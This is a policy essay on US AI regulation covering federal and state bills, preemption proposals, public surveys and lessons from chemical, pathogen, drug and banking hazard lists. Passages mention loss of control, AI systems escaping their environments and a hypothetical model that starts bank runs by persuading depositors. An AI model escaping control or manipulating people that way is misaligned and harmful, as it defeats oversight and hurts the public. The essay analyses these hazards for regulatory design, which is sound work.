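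The Science Committee's ten bills would have done little about structural harm even if all of them had become law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), most dealt with research, training or voluntary standards. One would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorised $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. A Democratic member said the majority threatened to pull the bill if she offered an amendment for the government to study how data centres affect nearby communities.

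By September the July break-in and companies' own warnings had made AI safety a prominent issue, but congressional leaders did not agree that they should act. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal close to a vote (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Several bills did address catastrophic hazards. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

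On 16 September the House passed a bill that would require state utility regulators to consider charging AI data centres the full cost of the new power they need. Regulators would only have to consider the charge, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called the measure "relatively toothless". The bill still responds to a structural harm, since many data centres together raise household bills, and the charge would shift those costs from households to data centres.

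Congress has done little about the harms that a short list would leave to it, which undermines one simple argument for such a list, that officials can handle weapons while Congress handles everything else. But Congress hasn't created the regulator for weapons either, so its record isn't evidence that legislators neglect structural harms in particular. A short list does let the government act repeatedly after a single vote. A regulator for biological uplift could respond to ten dangerous models under the same statute, whereas Congress would need new majorities to act on competition, employment and electricity.

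Unelected officials make more federal AI rules than Congress does. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 59 AI-related regulations from federal agencies in 2024, up from 25 the year before. Legislators also get much of their information from the industry. Companies supplied 37% of the 102 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2025, more than any other group, while universities supplied 15%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This weakens the claim that a matter left to elected politicians will reflect what voters want, though it doesn't make Congress illegitimate.

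### What the states have enacted

State legislatures are far more active. They introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, compared with 634 and 99 in 2024, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) uses a broader count that gives 159 AI laws for 2025. By 1 July 2026, states had enacted another 109, as well as 28 on data centres.

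These totals make the states look stricter than they are. The Future of Privacy Forum counts just 27 laws in 14 states between 2023 and 2025 that affect private developers and users of AI. The larger totals can include laws that restrain no company, such as those that set up a study group or tell a state agency how to buy software.

Still, some of the laws in Babwah Brennen's review address harms that a short list would omit. Fourteen laws passed in the first half of 2026 concern companion chatbots, eight from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. At least six laws restrict how health insurers use AI. Democratic-controlled Connecticut and Republican-controlled Nebraska both limited the use of AI to adjust prices for customers. On data centres, Oklahoma required electricity companies to charge very large customers for the costs those customers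 cause, and Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment.

States have made less progress where the parties disagree about fairness. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by algorithms in 2024, then greatly narrowed it in 2026 after years of debate. Babwah Brennen also doesn't identify any group of laws about companies' political power or the state's dependence on those companies. Legislators seem to act most readily when they can point to a victim, such as a teenager or a household with a higher bill, and gradual disempowerment has no such victim until quite late.

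Catastrophic hazards have been a small part of state legislatures' work on AI. Only Illinois has followed California and New York in passing a general law on frontier models, and its law adds a requirement for yearly independent audits. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that Illinois can run a demanding audit programme for technology companies based in other states. He sees expertise as the main reason to have a federal regulator and wants Congress to start building one well before an emergency.

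### How preemption changes the bargain

A short federal list leaves other matters to state legislatures only if Congress does not preempt state laws on them. If Congress gives a regulator power over three hazards and preempts state laws only on those three, a state can still regulate chatbots or insurers' use of AI. But if Congress preempts state AI laws in general, a harm outside the list may have no regulator.

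In 2025 the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, without creating a federal regulator. The clause covered most state laws limiting AI models or automated decisions. Supporters later offered five years as a compromise, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

Later proposals would displace less, but they differ a good deal from one another:

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What it would leave to states |
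|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | For three years, laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Laws that apply to everyone, and rules on how companies offer and use AI after release |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | For three years, laws on frontier AI such as those of California, New York and Illinois | Child safety and other subjects that the bill names |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version, as Hashim and colleagues described it in December 2026) | No state laws that are stronger than the federal rules | Stronger rules on the same hazards |
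| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Only laws on tasks that Congress expressly takes over, and only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Everything else, including lawsuits under state law |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Laws on frontier AI, and any attempt by a state legislature or court to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | Child safety and other subjects that the bill names |

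The phrase "specifically regulating" has no settled meaning. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, whatever it claims to regulate. He cites a case about California's ban on selling meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. Federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it effectively did that. A state that banned the sale of chatbots trained in a certain way could lose for the same reason.

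To stop companion chatbots from discouraging users who want to end a conversation, a state could require companies to show an hourly reminder to take a break. Companies can add the reminder after release, so the law would probably survive the June draft. The state could instead forbid companies to train models to prolong conversations. That would regulate development, which the draft defines to include setting a model's training objectives, so the draft would displace the law for three years. The federal list covers only catastrophes, and no other regulator would replace the state.

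Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace several existing laws, including Texas's ban on developing AI with intent to produce child sexual abuse material. He is more worried about laws states haven't written yet. As AI becomes more capable, legislators will probably want to pass laws in 2027 or 2028 that would have had no chance in 2026, and the draft could stop them. He would accept strong federal rules on catastrophic risk if they replaced only state rules on the same subject.

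The clause would still allow some remedies for concentrated power. A state could limit the share of its public services that depends on one supplier, because that would regulate buyers, and the draft leaves the use of AI to the states. The harms most likely to be left without a regulator are those that a company can fix only by changing how it trains a model.

There is also a democratic argument for preemption. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, so California's rules on training also affect people in Texas, who cannot vote in California, whereas Congress represents people in both states. But this argument supports Congress making rules about training much more strongly than it supports forbidding California to act while Congress does nothing.

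Anthropic's framework came closest to making preemption a fair exchange among the proposals that could still displace stronger state laws on frontier AI. Under it, states would keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, and courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from claims under other state laws. Anthropic's draft bill four months later combined a weaker federal power to block models with broader preemption, in language that Anthropic has since called "not precise enough", as Hashim reports.

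Even the threat of preemption may influence state legislators. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a new task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to explore withholding broadband money from states whose laws they considered onerous. The order said the federal government should not preempt state laws on child safety or data centre infrastructure. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. Child safety and data centres were among the most common subjects. Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have contributed to this pattern, but notes that both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. States with more broadband money at stake showed no clear tendency to hold back.

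### What the public wants regulated

Supporters of a short list need voters to agree about catastrophic hazards, and the democratic argument for the list assumes that voters disagree about many of the other hazards. Surveys provide better evidence of the agreement than of the disagreement.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Their report, *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, found that 80% preferred the rules, as did large majorities of both parties' supporters. The question is better than most because it includes a tradeoff. But it combines safety with data security, so a respondent may have had stolen passwords in mind rather than a biological weapon.

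A British poll covered hazards closer to those on the lists. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Three-quarters wanted the law to prohibit AI systems that can escape their environments, and 63% wanted it to prohibit systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful. The gap is too large to be chance in a sample of that size. It fits the earlier judgement that people agree more about escapes than about automated AI research, although a majority wanted to ban each. Neither question mentioned medical advances or foreign rivals, and support might fall if they did.

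The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the UK in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), and 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. This is strong support for a power that AISI lacks, but weaker support for limiting regulators to a short list of catastrophic capabilities, because "serious harm" could cover a chatbot that encourages suicide as easily as help with a nerve agent.

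Americans often mention structural harms when they describe the dangers of AI in their own words. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, and 57% rated the risks to society as high. When asked why, this group most often mentioned the weakening of human skills and relationships, which no bill's hazard list includes. In an earlier Pew survey, 56% of the public were very or extremely concerned that AI would cost people their jobs, compared with 25% of AI experts. A regulator with a list drawn up by experts could therefore do its job well and still disappoint many voters.

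Public concern about AI also looks fairly settled. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to say so, but 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. This gap may partly reflect who was president, in which case it could reverse after an election. An agency whose head the president can dismiss would be exposed to these swings in trust.

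All of these surveys came before the July 2026 break-in, which may have hardened opinions about loss of control. None asked people to choose between a short list and a broader mandate. The chatbot laws are useful evidence because legislators had to agree on their wording. Republican and Democratic states adopted similar warnings and rules on self-harm, but they split over how strictly to verify users' ages. People can evidently agree about a harm that is not catastrophic and still disagree about the remedy, so the harms on a list of catastrophic hazards are not the same as the harms people agree about.

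## Other fields: how regulators with hazard lists have fared

American drafters added loss of control to their hazard lists within about 18 months, but those lists were only proposals. A list that is already law is harder to change, because companies have planned around it and supporters of a change have to win enough votes. Governments have faced this problem for decades with lists of nerve agents, dangerous germs and recreational drugs. In a related case, central bankers met one clear goal while another danger grew.

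### Nerve agents: a list beside a general ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty with 193 members, combines a list with a much broader ban. Under the definition published by the OPCW, the organisation that implements the treaty, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The list, which is divided into three "schedules", serves the narrower purpose of determining which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but it still counts as a chemical weapon if an army drops it on a town.

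When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, its schedule of chemicals with few uses except as weapons left out the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. Western governments knew about the Novichoks but feared that listing them would expose intelligence sources and advertise a new class of weapon, according to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020). An AI regulator could face the same problem, since a public law that names a new way to cause a disaster also draws attention to it.

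In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. According to Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, a British inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death. Russia has denied involvement.

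The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals was not extended until 27 months after the Salisbury attack. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces the steps. Several countries called for an amendment in April 2018, but no formal proposal came until October, from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. The OPCW's executive council approved it in January 2019. Russia objected within the 90 days the treaty allows, which sent the question to a conference of all the members. In November the conference adopted both the joint proposal and a revised Russian one, and the OPCW (2019) set 7 June 2020 as the date for the new entries to take effect. They were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997.

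The two sides also disagreed about how broad an entry should be. The joint proposal described two families of molecules, which by Kelle's count cover about 300 billion possible structures, even without some of the variations. Russia's version of the same families covered seven structures. Russia made the usual objection to catch-all clauses against the broader entry, complaining that it might include substances of fairly low toxicity.

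The new entries covered 300 billion structures but still left gaps. In August 2020, less than three months after they took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that had features of listed chemicals but was not on the list. Kelle concludes that no list, however long, will ever be complete.

The general ban covered both poisonings, so they were illegal despite the missing entries. But the missing entries did limit what governments had to declare. A country that dismantled a Novichok facility before Novichoks were added to the list in June 2020 didn't have to declare it. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that in April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia announced the demolition of the institute where Novichoks reportedly originated. An AI company that expected a new entry could similarly delete a model and its logs, so a law should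 require companies to keep their records once a regulator proposes one.

The general ban has been easy to interpret but hard to enforce. Navalny survived the Novichok but died in prison in February 2024. Two years later, the *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) announced that laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reported Russia's reply that the Convention does not cover epibatidine. By March the OPCW's director-general had confirmed that it does, according to Rampling, but Russia had still not answered other members' questions.

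AI legislators could not copy this ban, because it depends on purpose. Somebody who makes a nerve agent for no permitted reason has already broken the rule. Almost every AI developer has a permitted purpose, and the danger comes from what other people do with the model or what the model does by itself. A catch-all clause for AI would therefore have to refer to foreseeable effects, which would require the forecasting that a list is partly meant to avoid. An AI regulator would find it easier than the OPCW to add entries to its list, because a company can lobby against a new entry but doesn't have a seat on the body that approves it.

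### Pathogens: a two-year review that took almost five

American laboratories must register with the government before they work with "select agents", a group of organisms and toxins that includes the Ebola viruses. Congress set the criteria for the list in 2002 and let officials decide what goes on it. The health secretary must consider how an agent affects people, how contagious it is and whether treatments work, and must review the list at least every two years.

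The most recently completed review took much longer (Federal Register, 2024). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for comments in March 2020, and an expert committee met seven times that year. The CDC published its proposal in January 2024 and the final rule that December, and the changes took effect in January 2025. The pandemic probably explains some of the delay. Disagreement doesn't explain it, because 325 of the 335 comments in 2020 supported removing one or more species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect animals, and only two opposed this.

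*Brucella* rarely spreads between people, and antibiotics work against it. Commenters told the CDC that listing it had held back research on vaccines and tests and reduced the number of people entering the field. An outdated entry on a hazard list can therefore do harm, just as a missing one can. An AI law that restricted a hacking capability in 2027 might still keep a useful tool from hospital engineers in 2032, long after software companies had fixed the flaws that made it dangerous.

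Officials could miss the two-year deadline without consequence. Congress could make every entry lapse unless officials renewed it on time, but then a delay in one busy year might end the controls on anthrax. It would be safer to hold the officials accountable, for example by requiring the head of the agency to explain any delay at a public hearing.

The list has had serious omissions too. The CDC did not add the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak until 2012. Akst's *Cranking Up Biosecurity* reported the addition along with fears that it would hamper research. Yet the agency can move very fast. On 17 November 2021 the CDC (2021) listed hybrids of the original SARS virus and the one that causes Covid-19, and the rule took effect the same day. Laboratories had a month to declare any hybrids they held. The CDC saved time by consulting the public after the rule took effect. The comment period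 ran until January 2022, and the final rule followed in March 2023, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 Chimeric Viruses Guidance Overview* (2023).

That entry also departs from the usual practice of naming organisms. It covers what scientists produce when they deliberately give the Covid-19 virus certain dangerous features of its relative. The Covid-19 virus itself is not a select agent, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains. Species names are a poor guide to danger once people can alter genes. For example, the CDC had exempted a weakened strain of the Junín virus that doctors use as a vaccine, but it found that certain changes made the strain more virulent. The altered versions are select agents, according to the program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024).

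AI models raise a similar problem when users retrain them. If a law clears a model by name, the clearance should end when somebody changes the model's capabilities or removes its safeguards.

Listing a dangerous AI capability the day it is identified would achieve less than listing a virus that quickly. Officials can visit the laboratories that hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins on the US government's list, but nobody can recall the copies of a downloaded model. Dangerous capabilities are also harder to identify, because an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do a dangerous task, takes months. A laboratory can usually identify a bacterium within days.

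### British drugs: from a list to a general ban

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 made it a crime to sell the drugs on its list. Chemists learned to alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result as a "legal high". Mephedrone, a stimulant, spread across the country in 2009. Ministers banned it in April 2010, but by then sellers had other products ready.

Parliament first tried to make listing faster. Since 2011 ministers have been able to ban a drug for up to 12 months while expert advisers study it, but the order lapses after 40 days of parliamentary time unless both Houses approve it. Ministers used this power to ban methoxetamine, an anaesthetic-like drug, in April 2012, and a permanent ban followed in February 2013. The procedure closely resembles what Tucker recommends for an agency that reaches the limits of its powers.

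Sellers still moved faster. In 2015 the policing minister, Mike Penning, promised that a new law would "put an end to the game of cat and mouse", according to Left Foot Forward's *Remember ministers said a blanket ban on anything psychoactive* (2018). The Psychoactive Substances Act took effect in May 2016. It bans the supply of any substance that people are likely to use for its psychoactive effects, regardless of how harmful it is, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of ‘legal highs’?* Parliament now had to list what was allowed, such as medicines, tobacco and caffeine.

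Lawyers soon argued over the Act's definition of a psychoactive substance, which is one that affects a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Poppers, which people inhale for a brief high, work by widening blood vessels. The government's advisers concluded in 2016 that this affected the brain only indirectly, so the Act did not cover poppers, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal held that indirect effects counted. The Act's exemption for medicines caused a separate dispute over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which hospitals use as an anaesthetic. Two prosecutions failed in 2017 over whether the gas was exempt, before the Court of Appeal ruled that canisters sold for fun were not exempt.

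In November 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the 1971 list, more than seven years after Parliament adopted a general ban that was supposed to make listing unnecessary. The ban covers supply but not possession outside prisons, and ministers wanted to punish people for carrying the gas. Unlike a catch-all clause, a list lets legislators choose a different penalty for each hazard.

The 2016 Act required an official review after 30 months (Russell Webster, 2018). The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* compared outcomes before and after the ban. Shops had largely stopped selling the drugs openly, but dealers were selling stronger versions on the streets at higher prices, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of ‘legal highs’ move to streets following head shop closures*. According to the UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, the review found that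 use fell considerably among adults, mostly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs. It also found that new substances kept appearing and that many homeless people and prisoners still used synthetic cannabinoids.

In *We predicted banning legal highs wouldn't work* (The Conversation, 2018), academics saw the review as confirming their fears. Humphries (2022), in *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, similarly contrasted politically convenient legislation with reducing harm. The critics are right that Penning's promise failed, but closing the shops probably put off many casual users. Fashions in drugs change quickly, so comparing the years before and after the Act can't establish how much of the fall it caused.

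A general ban on dangerous AI models would be much harder to define. Pharmacologists can at least test whether a substance acts on the nervous system, whereas nearly every capable model could help somebody do harm. If the law banned all such models with listed exceptions, almost every useful model would need an exception, and the regulator would in effect be licensing the whole industry. Enforcement would be easier in one way, because frontier developers are few and have a lot to lose, so they are unlikely to start selling illegally. But their customers could still switch to illicitly resold access or to downloadable models from abroad, as some attackers already have.

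### Central banks: low inflation before a banking crisis

In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England an inflation target and control of interest rates. It also moved the supervision of banks to a new body, the Financial Services Authority. The Bank did very well against its target, and inflation stayed within one percentage point of it until 2007. That September, Britain had its first big bank run in more than a century, when depositors queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that had relied on short-term borrowing.

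The Bank's short list of hazards in effect covered price stability but not the danger that many banks might fail together. The Financial Services Authority concentrated on individual firms. Parliament closed the gap with a law in 2012, and a new Financial Policy Committee at the Bank received its legal powers in April 2013, five and a half years after the run.

The Bank of England had anticipated part of the problem. It had published regular reports on financial stability since 1996, and in 2006 it warned that investors were accepting unusually little reward for taking risks. But it couldn't order banks to hold more capital. Mervyn King, then its governor, complained in 2009 that the Bank could do no more than "issue sermons or organise burials". Requiring a regulator to report dangers outside its list does little good if nobody with the power to act has to respond.

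A broader mandate wouldn't necessarily have helped. The US Federal Reserve supervised many banks, and from 1994 it had the power to ban unfair mortgage lending. It made no broad use of that power until July 2008, after the market for risky mortgages had collapsed. This fits the multitask model, since inflation was much easier to measure than unfair lending, but many officials also believed that lenders would be careful with their own money.

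Britain's current process for extending the committee's powers is more encouraging. In October 2014 the committee asked for the power to limit how much banks lend against a home's value or a borrower's income. Parliament approved, and the power took effect in April 2015. This took only six months because the 2012 law had already set out how the Treasury could propose a new tool and both Houses could vote on it. An AI law could let a regulator ask to add a hazard to its list in the same way.

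The comparison understates the difficulty for AI regulators in some respects. Central banks neglected bank runs, a hazard known for centuries, and Britain had another regulator formally responsible for banks. A short AI list might omit a hazard that nobody has yet seen and that no other regulator covers.

### What the AI texts borrow

Drafters of AI laws often include no way to update them. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because a law can otherwise soon stop covering what its drafters intended. They point out that California's vetoed SB 1047 had almost no provision for updates beyond an adjustment for inflation.

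The later texts do more, although the emergency column of any comparison would be nearly empty:

| Way to keep the law current | AI texts that have something like it |
|---|---|
| Scheduled review | S. 5616 required a study of new risks every two years. California's SB 53 requires yearly advice, from 2027, on which models and developers to cover. Anthropic's June framework has a yearly review of which developers to cover. |
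| Emergency listing | None of these texts. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework allow emergency action, but not against a hazard outside their lists. |
| Approval by the legislature | The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In the United States, adding a hazard takes an ordinary law. |
| Expiry date | Most major provisions of the June 2026 Great American AI Act draft end after three years. |
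| Catch-all clause | The EU's Code of Practice, and SB 1047 |
| Duty to report unlisted dangers | S. 5616 required reports to Congress on new risks. The June draft has CAISI report gaps in its legal authority. |

Most of these provisions update a law's coverage but not its list of hazards. Anthropic accepts that its four risks "may need to be adjusted over time", but the yearly review in its framework concerns only which developers qualify. The framework also gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, but a company that noticed an unlisted danger before anybody was hurt would have no clear duty to tell the government. Drafters could easily fix both problems by adding the hazard list to the yearly review and requiring companies to report any new danger of comparable severity.

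The June draft relies heavily on expiry. The Cato Institute objected that a system meant to last for years could end after three on a political whim. The same date would apply to CAISI, the audits, the transparency rules and the preemption of state laws, so Congress would have to pass another law to let a bad provision lapse and keep the rest. It makes more sense to put a short expiry date on new or disputed entries and to subject the whole system to a compulsory review like the one in Britain's drug law.

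Legislators who fear that a regulator will abuse a power to add hazards can limit that power with a purpose clause, as Weil and colleagues recommend. The clause states the law's purpose and how far later updates may go. For example, it could allow new entries only for dangers that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of economic loss, and rule out entries based on a model's political opinions.

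### One new hazard under two designs

None of the American hazard lists would cover a model that could start bank runs by phoning hundreds of thousands of depositors, answering their questions in a friendly voice and persuading each of them that their bank was about to fail. The model would be under human control, and it would use no weapon and break into no computer.

Two imaginary laws take effect on 1 January 2027. One follows the June draft, with a fixed list, briefings to Congress and a three-year expiry date. The other allows same-day listing, as the CDC does, and requires a vote, as Britain's temporary drug bans do.

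| Date | Fixed list with briefings | Emergency listing with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | An evaluator discovers the capability in a simulation. | The same |
| 16 March 2027 | The evaluator mentions it to the regulator, although nobody has to. | The developer reports it on the last day of a 15-day deadline. |
| 15 April 2027 | The regulator makes a note for its next briefing. | The regulator lists the hazard for 180 days, with immediate effect. |
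| 14 June 2027 | | Public comments close. |
| 12 October 2027 | | The entry lapses unless Congress has voted to keep it. |
| 1 December 2027 | The regulator briefs Congress. | |
| 31 July 2028 | A Senate committee approves an amendment. | |
| 19 May 2029 | The amendment becomes law. | |
| 1 January 2030 | The whole law expires unless Congress renews it. | |

The fixed-list timeline assumes that the last stages take as long as the TAKE IT DOWN Act took to go from committee approval to enactment, which is generous given how few AI bills Congress passes. Even so, the binding rule comes almost 27 months after the first warning, about as long as the Novichok amendment took, and little more than seven months before the law expires. Emergency listing produces a binding rule in 45 days. If the chance of an attack were 0.5% a month until a rule took effect, the total chance would be about one in eight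 under the fixed list and less than 1% under emergency listing.

Emergency listing would also give an official a lot of power for six months. An administration that disliked a company could claim to have found a hazard in its newest model just before release. The purpose clause would help prevent this, as would letting the company challenge the entry in court immediately. The entry also needn't block any model. The regulator could start by ordering the developer to stop its models from making bulk phone calls to bank customers, which would cost far less than withdrawing them.

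The vote may be the weakest part of the design in the United States. A British government usually has a majority in the Commons and can expect approval for its orders, but Congress might do nothing by 12 October, and the entry would lapse while the danger remained. Congress cannot solve this by letting the entry stand unless one chamber objects, because the Supreme Court ruled out one-chamber vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). It could commit to a vote by a fixed date, though either chamber can change its own rules. It could also let the regulator renew an entry once, for another 180 days, if the regulator publishes new evidence.

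Both timelines start when an evaluator discovers the danger, and even under the faster design the developer still has to pass the finding to the regulator. A company about to release a profitable model might be slow to decide whether a simulated bank run is comparable to a biological attack. The law should therefore let evaluators report directly to the regulator and bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop them.
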